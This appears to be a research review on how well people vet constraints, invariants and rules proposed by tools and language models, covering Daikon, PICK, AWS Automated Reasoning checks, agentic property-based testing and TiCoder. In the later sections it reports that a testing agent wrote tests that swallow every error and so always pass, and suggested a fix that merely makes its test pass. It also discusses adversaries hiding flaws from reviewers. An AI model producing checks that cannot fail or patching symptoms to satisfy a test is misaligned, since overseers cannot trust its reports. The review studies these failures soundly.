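| Polynomial, KAIST | 124 | 21% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 17% |
| Polynomial, KNU | 84 | 17% | 68.3% | 54.7% | 12% |

Depending on the group, the students wrongly rejected 9.1% to 31.7% of true candidates and wrongly accepted 26.1% to 58.6% of false ones. Staats and colleagues had expected students to accept some false candidates, but were surprised that they rejected so many true ones, since that means believing in a counterexample that does not exist.

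### How much vetting removes

Of the 85 candidates for the stack, 55 were true and 30 were false. At the average KNU rates, students would accept 41 of the true candidates and 18 of the false ones, so about 30% of the accepted candidates would be false, compared with 35% before review. They would discard 14 true candidates and 12 false ones. The same calculation for the other groups shows that students discarded more true candidates than false ones in five of the six, partly because there were more true ones to discard.

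The effect of vetting on the mix depends on a single ratio:

(false : true after vetting) = (false : true before vetting) × (share of false candidates accepted ÷ share of true candidates accepted)

For the stack at KNU, the ratio is 58.6 ÷ 74.5, or 0.79. A ratio of 0 would mean that vetting removed every false constraint, while a ratio of 1 would mean that it made the set smaller but no more reliable. The best group, the KAIST students with the matrix, had a ratio of 0.34.

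Rejecting a true invariant also matters, because it may be the only one that would have caught a particular error. It is unclear how much the students lost this way, since many of Daikon's true invariants are trivial or redundant.

### Which candidates fool people

Staats and colleagues examined false candidates that more than 80% of students tended to misjudge. One concerned the stack's method for reading its top element, which returns null, Java's marker for "no object", when the stack is empty. Daikon proposed that the method returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is plausible but false, because a program can put a null on the stack, and the method then returns null although the stack is not empty.

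Another such candidate was that a newly created matrix holds the same elements as the array it was created from. This fails only because Daikon's function for comparing two arrays returns "false" when both are null. The students could see that function's definition, but the candidate looked too obvious to check.

In the stack example, the tests did not cover an unusual case that most students also failed to think of, so the mined candidate matched what they expected. This kind of error is worrying for questions that nobody can answer, because experts would find it hardest to doubt a candidate that agrees with their expectations.

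Such extreme cases were rare, however. No group unanimously misjudged more than six true candidates or more than six false ones. Students disagreed on most of the difficult candidates, and in most groups those who judged them correctly also did best overall. Having several people vet each candidate might therefore catch some errors, though a majority vote would still have accepted the candidate about null.

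The researchers could not determine what made a candidate hard to judge. They compared accuracy with the students' grades, years of programming and confidence, and with the length and complexity of each invariant. No correlation exceeded 0.3, and none was consistent across the groups. The KNU students also did not do significantly better on the simpler class. The experiment had only three to seven students per class at each university, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that experienced people can vet candidates safely.

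### Vetting with a checker

These results contradicted an earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst, in which most users said that removing Daikon's false candidates was easy. *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (Nimmer, 2002) describes the experiment. The 41 participants, mostly computer science graduate students, had up to an hour per class to annotate small Java classes until ESC/Java, which checks for possible run-time errors, gave no more warnings. Some started with almost no annotations, some had help from a version of Houdini, and some started with Daikon's candidates.

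One of the classes was the stack that Staats and colleagues used ten years later. Some participants received candidates that Daikon had mined from a very small set of tests, and only 54% of those for the stack were correct. Yet when time ran out, ESC/Java could verify an average of 98% of the annotations on the stack and one other class. Participants who started with Daikon's candidates did no worse on this measure than the others. Excluding the hardest class, which nobody completed, 71% of attempts with either tool succeeded, compared with 36% without one.

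The checker probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. When a candidate was false, ESC/Java usually gave a warning that pointed to it, so participants could delete it and run the checker again without having to find the error themselves.

Even so, some participants believed one false candidate and spent time trying to get ESC/Java to verify it. The candidate concerned a class that stores groups of elements as trees, in which each element points to a parent. In the smaller test sets, every parent happened to have a lower number than its children, so Daikon proposed this as a rule. The textbook diagrams given to participants showed the same pattern. A warning from ESC/Java could mean either that a candidate was false or that the checker needed another annotation to prove a true one.

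This kind of checker cannot help when people distrust the program, because it only compares candidates with what the program does. If the stack had contained a bug, a participant trying to clear warnings might have deleted the true constraint that the bug violated.

### Postconditions written by language models

Language models write constraints that are easier to read than Daikon's, but people still struggle to reject the false ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 short functions, each with one true and one false postcondition written by older OpenAI models. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with its description, code and one of the postconditions, and judged whether the postcondition was correct.

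The programmers accepted 74% of the true postconditions but rejected only 49% of the false ones. They spent roughly 100 seconds on each postcondition, about four times as long as the KNU students had for each stack candidate. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people miss false candidates. Programmers who correctly rejected a false postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

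The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements common to two lists, in order and without repeats. Of the programmers who saw the true postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the false one rejected it. The false postcondition goes through the first list, collects every value that is also in the second list and occurs once in the result, and requires the result to equal the collected values in order. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but this postcondition rejects it. The first list contains 1 twice, so the postcondition collects 1 twice and requires [1, 1], even though the phrase "occurs once in the result" seems to take care of repeats.

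At these rates, the programmers accepted false invariants 0.69 times as often as true ones (51 ÷ 74), and this ratio determines how much vetting helps. In the study of Oca, which mines invariants with a language model, 18% of the invariants that survived the tests were false. If reviewers vetted those invariants as accurately as these programmers, about 13% of the ones they accepted would still be false.

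Programmers' confidence did not predict whether they were right. They rated it at about 4 out of 5 whether the postcondition was true or false, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Experience with programming, Python or writing such conditions did not predict accuracy either.

Plain-English explanations of the postconditions did not help overall, even when they were accurate. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. This matters because a model that proposes a candidate will usually explain it too.

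The researchers also asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they judged five postconditions each. Most compared the parts of the postcondition with the description and checked whether anything was missing. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that a postcondition was wrong, they worked through an example that it would reject. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. So if a false candidate seems plausible, people may never look for the example that would refute it.

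People also find it hard to judge whether a whole specification is adequate. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) used signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. They showed 62 people sets of constraints for an agent in a game of capture the flag, and asked whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. Average accuracy was 45%. Participants tended to say yes, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. Education and familiarity with formal methods affected accuracy in this study, unlike in those of Daikon's invariants and Python postconditions.

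### Why favourable ratings are weak evidence

Some researchers ask people to rate specifications rather than find errors in them. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) present *SpecSyn*, a tool that uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. They asked 17 students, all trained in the notation, to rate specifications for 14 functions from 1 to 5. For each function, the students saw the output of SpecSyn and three other tools, along with a human-written reference specification, without knowing which was which.

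The students rated how well the specifications captured what the function was meant to do. SpecSyn averaged 4.07, the reference 3.95 and an older tool, SpecGen, 3.92, but the differences between these three were not statistically significant. The other two tools averaged much lower, at 2.93 and 1.62, so the students did distinguish very poor specifications from good ones.

A verifier found a difference between SpecSyn and SpecGen that the ratings did not show. On the whole benchmark, with GPT-5 as the model, the verifier confirmed 97% of SpecSyn's conditions and 83% of SpecGen's. SpecSyn's conditions also covered 76% of the reference specifications, compared with 60% for SpecGen's. The gap may have been smaller in the user study, because Ma and colleagues chose only functions for which every tool had produced something. The ratings cannot show whether the students noticed the errors in the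 conditions, because nobody asked them to find any.

Reviewers can rate a false condition highly because it reads well and seems to cover the description, which is why most programmers accepted the false postcondition for common elements. The experts who labelled a Dafny specification "strong" when it accepted an empty list made a similar mistake about completeness. In the Python experiment, programmers' completeness ratings for the true postconditions rose only weakly with the number of bugs each could detect (correlation 0.18). To measure whether reviewers would catch errors, researchers have to include candidates they know are false and count how many the reviewers accept.

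### Choosing a formula by judging cases

Since people rarely look for a counterexample until they suspect an error, a tool could find revealing examples for them. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that does this. The user describes what they want, and a language model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four. PICK then computes concrete cases on which the candidates disagree and shows them to the user two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure", and never has to read a formula.

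When the user accepts a case, every candidate that also accepts it gets a vote in its favour, and every other candidate gets a vote against. When the user rejects a case, the candidates that accept it get a vote against. The others get no vote, so that a candidate can't win only because the user disliked everything else. Two votes against eliminate a candidate. In the standard version of the tool, the last candidate left wins if it has at least one vote in its favour.

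In the published example, the user wants a pattern that recognises Unix file paths, which are the addresses of files and folders on a computer.

| Text | User's verdict | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | for | against | against | for |
| ../a/ | accept | against | for | against, out | for |
| /a | accept | for | against, out | | for |
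| // | reject | against, out | | | no vote |

The first two texts form one round. The user accepts both, but candidate 3 rejects both, so it is eliminated. Candidates 1 and 2 each have one vote for and one against, and are kept. PICK then looks for texts that separate the three remaining candidates. The second round eliminates candidates 1 and 2, which leaves candidate 4.

The result depends on the user's judgment of each case. Unix systems generally accept // as another way of writing the top-level folder. If the user wanted a pattern for every path that Unix accepts, the last verdict was wrong and so is the winning pattern. Both are right if the user wanted to exclude such paths, but PICK cannot determine which the user wanted.

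Prasad and colleagues set the threshold at two votes after trying one in pilot experiments. With a one-vote threshold, a single mistake could eliminate the right candidate, and many participants ended up with no candidates. If no candidates remain under the two-vote threshold, either none of them fit or the user's verdicts are inconsistent. The user can then correct earlier verdicts or reword the description. After a rewording, PICK applies the existing verdicts to the new candidates.

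### Reading formulas compared with classifying cases

To test PICK, Prasad and colleagues recruited people with programming experience through an online platform. Four tasks used regular expressions, which are patterns that specify which texts to accept, and three used access policies, which specify who may do what with a document or a machine. On each task, 50 people read the candidates and either picked one or said that none was right. Another 50 classified cases with the candidates in view, and 50 more did so without seeing them. The table gives the share of each group that reached the right result, and † marks a statistically significant gain over the first group.

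| Task | Reading candidates | Classifying cases, candidates shown | Classifying cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% † | 72% † |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% † |
| Dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70% † | 66% † |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for company documents | 40% | 66% † | 70% † |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68% † | 66% |
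| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Classifying cases gave a higher score in all 14 comparisons, and the gain was significant in eight. Some of the smaller gains might not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Letting people also see the candidates made no significant difference.

The largest gains came on tasks where one well-chosen case exposes an error that readers miss. In the first task, a word had to have at least two letters, with a b in every even position. Of the 50 people who read the patterns, 19 chose one that accepts only words with an even number of letters, so it wrongly rejects "aba". In the task on dates, 19 readers chose a pattern that allows 31 days in April but only 30 in January. Few people would accept 04/31/2026 as a date written out, but the pattern that allows it is a long string of digits and brackets. None of the 13 readers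 who said they used regular expressions regularly got both of these tasks right.

The gain on dates may be exaggerated because none of the four candidates was right. Anyone who eliminated them all got the task right, even if they misjudged cases along the way. On the access policies, one candidate was right, but people who classified cases were two to four times as likely as readers to end up with none. That mistake is still safer than picking a slightly wrong policy, which people may use without knowing there is a problem.

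A third experiment used linear temporal logic, another notation for conditions on sequences of events. Participants saw sequences of coloured lights and judged whether each one fitted a description such as "Red is on in exactly one state". The candidates were formulas, some of them wrong, that people trained in the logic had written for the same descriptions in two earlier studies. The participants needed no knowledge of the logic and did not see the formulas, yet they arrived at the right one in 56% of attempts. The trained people had been right 43% of the time in one study and 44% in the other.

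The comparison favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices only had to narrow down a list that included the right one. Only one of the three descriptions showed a significant difference. Even so, novices who could not have read the candidate formulas chose between them about as well as trained people could write their own.

Participants who found the right formula had to classify a median of eight cases to choose among three candidates, and 14 to choose among nine. In each of the seven tasks in the table, between 16% and 42% of those who classified cases did not get the right result.

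### Where cases can replace formulas

PICK needs a notation in which a program can compute where two candidates differ, such as regular expressions, temporal logic or simple access policies. No program can always do this for postconditions in an ordinary programming language, although a search will often find a case that separates two candidates. Other researchers are extending the approach within temporal logic. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the person only labels sequences of events and answers questions in plain language.

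PICK selects cases on which the candidates differ, so it may never show a case that all of them get wrong, for example because they are all based on the same misreading of "remove duplicates".

The user must also be able to judge the cases. Anyone can say whether 04/31 is a date, and the head of an accounts department can say whether a trainee should be able to edit a document. TiCoder, which asks users about tests, relies on the same ability. But some cases may be impossible for anyone to judge. If two candidates about the shortest route differ only on maps too large to solve, the user can only answer "unsure", and neither candidate is ruled out.

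## What happens when proposed constraints are put to work?

Anyone who uses proposed constraints has to decide when a person should review them. Amazon sells a service that checks answers against a set of rules, which an expert can vet first. Researchers at Anthropic and Northeastern University built an agent that proposes constraints and immediately tests software against them, so people review a constraint only when a program seems to violate it.

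### Rules vetted before use

Automated Reasoning checks is a service for companies whose chatbots answer questions on topics such as refunds, parental leave or mortgages. A company uploads its policy document, language models turn the text into logical rules, and the service checks the chatbot's answers against them. Most of what is known about its performance comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells it.

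In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the service extracts the rules. It cuts the document into passages, and a model turns the statements in each passage into variables and rules. For example, a park's price list yields a variable for whether it is low season and a rule that the low-season fee is 75% of the usual one. The service then merges variables that mean the same thing, so that it can apply rules from different passages together.

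The expert who vets the rules does not have to read logic, because the service displays them in structured English. It generates this text from templates so that no model can distort the rules by paraphrasing them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a report that links each rule to the supporting numbered statements in the document. The report also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how faithful they are to it.

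The expert can also judge cases, as PICK's users do. The service generates scenarios from the rules, and the expert says whether each one could really happen. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends that anyone who is not an expert in logic start with these scenarios. The expert can then add their own questions and answers, with the verdict they expect for each. A newer tool diagnoses failed tests and proposes changes to the rules, but a person has to approve each change.

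Once the rules are in force, three language models separately translate each question and answer into premises and a claim. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service reports an ambiguity unless all three agree. If they do, the solver checks whether the rules and premises prove the claim, contradict it or do neither.

An and colleagues give the example of a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit the park in low season. The chatbot answers that this is not enough. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can also pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth $1, but using credits lowers the discount to 25%.

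| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Actual cost to the visitor | $32.50 | $32.13 ($23.13 in cash and $9 for the credits) |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by buying credits, so the chatbot's answer does not follow from the rules. The solver found this case, but two Claude models from 2025 marked the answer correct.

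The solver's proof is reliable only if the translations of the policy and the answer are both accurate. An expert can vet the policy's translation, but the service translates each answer as it arrives, with no expert there to check. A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service might approve this claim if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

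### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, specifies that the figure applies to unambiguous translations. The technical paper reports a similar number, 99.4%, for a measure it calls soundness:

Amazon's soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

A sound constraint never rejects a right answer, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100% on Amazon's measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, and also report how many right answers each method approved. They ran each of 563 question-answer pairs three times, using rules that nobody had vetted.

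| Method | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Amazon's soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| The same with a single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges that must all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

The service approved only 15% of the correct answers. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% should not have passed, compared with 7.6% for the three judges. Its high score therefore comes largely from how rarely it approves anything. An and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for banks or hospitals, because a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or refer the question to a person. They note that they made the faulty answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, so real chatbot errors may be harder or easier to catch.

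One test of vetting used a single document, Ryanair's refund policy. With the unvetted rules, the service approved 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of the 18 other answers. After someone spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. The test is small, and only about a third of the questions were kept out of the vetting, but the improvement is large.

One fault in the unvetted rules would have been hard to find by reading them one at a time. Ryanair's policy states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it lists exceptions elsewhere, such as for passengers denied boarding. The model had turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. An expert who compared the rule with its source sentence would have found that they matched. The conflict appeared when a test question about denied boarding triggered both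 this rule and the one for the exception.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it, which only the airline can settle.

Outside assessments of the service are informal. The consultancy tecRacer tested it on an invented insurer that covers at most 50 zombies per incident (*The cure?*, 2025). When the chatbot answered that basic insurance would not cover 51, the service rated the answer valid in one run and ambiguous in another with the same data. Peter van der Putten of Leiden University told ITPro that such checks suit narrow domains with known rules but are no "generic silver bullet" (*AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*).

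*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) raises the broader objection that a statement can follow logically from true premises and still mislead people. For example, "some seniors get a discount" may follow from a park's rules, but a reader would conclude that other seniors do not get one.

### A bank and an access policy in late 2026

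*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste that also extracts its rules before it checks anything. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the rules from the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy. Experts can inspect and correct these rules before use. The model then compares each loan application with each rule, without a solver.

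In each of five runs, the model extracted 34 to 36 rules, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This is good evidence that it finds the important rules, but weaker evidence that it states them correctly, since a model can misread a paragraph the same way every time. On 11 real applications, the system caught 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy and some that the bank's staff had overlooked. It also raised false alarms. Of its 396 checks, 106 returned a result other than "compliant", or nearly ten per application, although some repeated the same finding.

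Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of rules that people have to read in advance. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turned 714 sentences into 1,148 rules about who may access what. Automated checks, including one that translates rules back into plain language, selected 73 of the sentences for human review. Those 73 contained 24 of the 31 real errors. A reviewer would have had to read only a tenth of the sentences, but would not have seen the other seven errors.

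### Properties that people see only after a failure

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) test proposed properties without vetting them first. Property-based testing means stating a property that should hold for all valid inputs and having a program search for an input that violates it. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, reads the code and documentation of a Python library and proposes properties, including metamorphic relations. It writes a test for each one and runs it on random inputs. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the test is at fault. If it concludes that the library is wrong, it writes a bug report.

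The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 popular packages and got 984 reports. They had the model score the reports, discarded the lowest-scoring fifth and drew 50 of the rest at random. Two of the researchers reviewed these and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to maintainers. Before they discussed the reports, their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even reviewers who understood the method often disagreed about what counted as a bug.

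One valid bug report concerned NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. NumPy has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. The agent tested that the function never returned a negative number and found that it sometimes did when the mean was very large. The maintainers accepted a fix.

One false report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent proposed that the result is always a Sunday, but for the year 2480 the function's Julian-calendar setting returned 19 April, which Python treats as a Friday because it calculates weekdays in the modern Gregorian calendar. The Julian date 19 April is 5 May in the Gregorian calendar, which is a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the function works as intended. Although Easter is always a Sunday, the proposed property doesn't hold for the function's output because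 the property omits a condition about calendars.

The model was better at ranking reports than at deciding which to write. The researchers wrote a scoring guide based on their review, and 18 of the 21 reports that got full marks from the model were valid. Review was still slow. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later phase in which three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports, taking an average of an hour per bug. The agent's work in the first phase had cost $5.56 per report.

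Review can be much faster when the reviewer already knows the answer. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests that passed on the old version of a program but failed on a proposed change. Automated assessors cut the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%. The researchers asked engineers about 41 failures, and eight proved to be real bugs, four of them serious. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, because engineers just had to say whether they had intended the change in behaviour. This kind of quick check isn't available for a scientific question that nobody can answer.

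### Constraints that never fire

Reviewing only violations saves a lot of reading. Amazon's service extracted 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. One person would need about 41 hours to vet them all at roughly 100 seconds each, the time Python programmers spent on each postcondition in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. But vetting every rule also covers constraints that a review of violations alone would miss.

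| Candidate | Vetted before use | Vetted on violation |
|---|---|---|
| False, and right answers violate it | The reviewer may reject it. If not, it blocks right answers. | A violation prompts someone to examine it |
| False, but no answer has violated it yet | The reviewer may reject it | Nobody examines it |
| True, but too weak to catch errors | The reviewer may strengthen it | Nobody examines it |

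Maaz and colleagues' agent reported nothing for 147 of the 933 modules. Those modules may be free of bugs, or the agent may have tested them against properties too weak to reveal them. The reports cover only failures, so readers cannot use them to tell these cases apart.

The agent has instructions to check that a passing test is meaningful, and this sometimes works. In one run, a test passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed any error. The agent noticed, removed the wrapping and found a bug. But the test printed in its Easter report has the same flaw. It catches every error, including its own failures, so it would pass whatever dates the function returned. The researchers could examine this test only because the agent had reported a failure, which the printed version could not have produced.

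Common measures of thoroughness can miss the problem too. In *Happiness U-Curve*, a keynote on testing, Kim (2026) calls the code coverage of model-written property tests for AI compilers "misleading". Coverage is the share of a program that the tests execute, and most of it here came from error-handling code.

A weak constraint can cause trouble even when it detects a bug. The agent's test for samples from a Wald distribution required only that they not be negative, and its report suggested replacing any negative sample with zero. The test would then pass, even though a Wald sample cannot be zero either. The researchers instead traced the bug to an unstable calculation and rewrote it, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. A reviewer who relied on the test alone would have had no reason to prefer their fix to the agent's, since both would pass.

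Some systems have people review at both points. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks contracts against an organisation's policies, legal experts can correct the extracted rules and judge the violations found using them. In one case, they left the rule alone and treated the violation as an exception for that contract. Before changing anything, reviewers have to decide whether the error is in how the system read the contract, how it combined the rules or the legal interpretation of that case.

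## Is reviewing constraints easier than reviewing answers?

A person would need about 41 hours to vet all the rules that Amazon's service extracted from one long document. In that time, the same person could read nearly 500 of a chatbot's answers at five minutes each. Which is the better use of the time depends on how many answers the rules will check, how often they will reject a good one, and whether people judge rules as accurately as they judge answers.

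### The case for constraints

Suppose an AI system draws up a school timetable with 1,200 lessons. One candidate constraint is that no teacher has two lessons at the same time. The head teacher can accept this in seconds, without reading the timetable or knowing how to make one. A program can then check this timetable and every later one against the constraint, whereas a person would have to go through 1,200 entries each time.

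Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant for a whole data structure can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

The time saved can be estimated. Let *k* be the number of candidates and *c* the time it takes to vet one. Reviewers spend *kc* once, however many answers follow. If a share *f* of *N* answers then raises a false alarm, and each alarm takes time *t* to clear, that adds *Nft*. Reading every answer would take *Na*, where *a* is the time per answer. Vetting constraints is therefore cheaper when

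*kc* + *Nft* < *Na*, or *N* > *kc* / (*a* − *ft*)

The second form applies only if *a* is greater than *ft*. Otherwise the false alarms alone take at least as long as reading the answers, and vetting never saves time. The formula leaves out the time spent on real errors, because someone has to deal with those under either method.

Say a team vets 20 candidate constraints at 100 seconds each, roughly the pace of the Python programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. That takes about 33 minutes. Suppose also that reading an answer takes five minutes and clearing a false alarm takes ten, because someone has to examine both the answer and the constraint.

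| Answers that raise a false alarm | Time saved per answer | Answers needed before vetting pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 seconds | 7 |
| 10% | 240 seconds | 9 |
| 30% | 120 seconds | 17 |
| 45% | 30 seconds | 67 |
| 50% | none | never pays off |

With 100 answers and false alarms on 10% of them, reviewing the constraints takes 2 hours 13 minutes, compared with 8 hours 20 minutes for reading the answers. Doubling the number of candidate constraints only doubles the break-even point, but a few more false alarms can eliminate the saving.

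Amazon's service shows how high the break-even point can be. In the tests described earlier, it approved 179 of 1,689 answers. If a person would otherwise spend five minutes reviewing each answer and could skip the approved ones, the service would save an average of 32 seconds per answer. At that rate, it would take about 4,600 answers to recover 41 hours of vetting. This estimate is rough because vetting would also change the approval rate.

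A busy chatbot would soon reach that number, but a hard scientific question may come up only once. With *N* = 1 and a 10% false alarm rate, vetting the 20 candidates saves time only if reading the answer would take more than 34 minutes.

The formula also assumes that both kinds of review miss the same errors. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, reviewers reading the answers miss 30% of the errors, the constraints miss 60%, and each missed error later takes up two hours. Using the constraints then adds 0.05 × 0.30 × 7,200 = 108 seconds per answer. With false alarms at 10%, this cuts the time saved per answer from 240 seconds to 132 and raises the break-even point from 9 answers to 16. If a missed error takes up more than about four and a half hours, vetting the constraints never saves time overall.

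When nobody can judge the answers, reviewing constraints instead does not fully solve the problem. If a constraint wrongly flags an answer, people have to judge that answer to clear the false alarm. If they can't, they have to discard either the answer or the constraint without knowing which is wrong.

### The case against constraints

Another candidate constraint for the timetable is that no two classes use the same room at the same time. This is false if two classes share the sports hall, though it looks as obvious as the first. To reject it, the head teacher has to think of the sports hall unprompted. Someone reading the timetable itself would see both classes listed there and know that this was fine. Unlike an answer, which is a single case, a constraint covers every case, including those the reviewer hasn't thought of.

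Formal notation makes this harder. In logic, the constraint on teachers might be written like this:

for all lessons *l* and *m*: if *l* ≠ *m* and time(*l*) = time(*m*), then teacher(*l*) ≠ teacher(*m*)

Without the condition *l* ≠ *m*, the formula would reject every timetable that contains a lesson, because each lesson has the same time and teacher as itself. A reader who knows what the formula is supposed to mean can easily overlook the missing condition. The experiments with Daikon's invariants and PICK showed that people often miss such mistakes.

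### Is checking easier than producing?

AI alignment researchers have long debated the more general question of whether checking work is easier than doing it. Paul Christiano thinks it usually is, so he expects people to be able to delegate much of AI safety work to AI systems. John Wentworth disagrees.

Wentworth gives a counterexample from computer science in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since one that just prints "hello" does. But no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

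Christiano replies that, in everyday experience, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. If someone asks for a program that stops and receives one they can't follow, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops.

Wentworth objects that this doesn't protect a reviewer from an adversary, who would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Christiano agrees that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but he adds that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it, so AI systems could help with the search. Another participant answers that confirming that no flaws remain is much harder, and that people need this assurance before they can rely on the work.

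In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most things in an ordinary house have defects that the owner would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice, and AI systems doing research for people might produce work with similar hidden defects. Wentworth says formal specifications are not an easy solution, because writing down what one wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

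One commenter suggests that Christiano needs only a weaker claim, that evaluating something takes less effort than making something of the same complexity. A buyer may overlook a fridge's defects and still do far better than someone who tries to build one.

A reviewer needs only one counterexample to reject a false candidate constraint, and anyone at the school can confirm the one about the sports hall once somebody mentions it, which supports Christiano's view. But to accept a candidate, the reviewer has to believe that no counterexample exists, which is the kind of claim Wentworth considers hard to check. The reviewer could send back every candidate that isn't obviously true, but the constraints needed to catch errors in a hard problem may not be obvious. Wentworth's argument about shopping applies to constraints that nobody thinks to propose.

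A proposer could also make checking easier by giving a proof or a reason with each constraint. One reply to Wentworth gives the example of multiplying two large primes, which is easy. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is very hard, but the check is easy if the primes are supplied too. A machine-checkable proof of a constraint would help a great deal, but a reason in plain English may not, judging by the Python programmers, who did no better overall with such explanations.

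### TiCoder: vetting tests before reading code

The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment with TiCoder, the tool that asks users about tests. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A language model writes several versions of a program and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and first asks the user about the test that divides the versions most evenly. It scores each test by counting the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger, so a test that two of five versions pass scores 2/3. If the user says that test is right, TiCoder discards the three versions that fail it, and if the user says it is wrong, TiCoder discards the two that pass.

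Lahiri calls the 15 participants professional developers, but nine of them came from universities and six from industry. Each did three short programming tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. For each task there were five programs, four of them wrong, and participants had to pick the right one or say that there was none. They used a different assistant for each task:

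- The first assistant showed all five programs.
- The second asked participants whether each of two proposed tests was right, discarded the programs that contradicted their verdicts and showed the rest.
- The third gave only the input of each test and asked participants for the correct output. It then discarded programs in the same way.

| | Five programs, no tests | Judging two tests | Supplying two outputs |
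|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

For correctness, only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Both assistants with tests significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time were not significant. The correctness figures are consistent with 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17 attempts being correct, which would account for all 45 attempts in the study. The main result therefore comes from only 28 attempts.

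The experiment compared reading five programs with reviewing two tests and then reading the three or four programs that usually remained. Nobody accepted a program based on the tests alone. Having fewer programs to choose from explains only part of the gain, since it would raise the odds of a correct random guess from one in five to between one in four and one in three. The tests probably also made the task clearer. Participants without them found it hard to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they had made up an example.

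The tests were also easier to check than most constraints. Each had one short input, so participants could work out the right output, and the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs.

Even so, supplying the right output was sometimes hard. In one example, the correct output was the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0, which is 0. Everyone who saw 0 proposed accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might not have noticed the mistake if the model had proposed 3. Accepting it would have caused TiCoder to discard the correct program.

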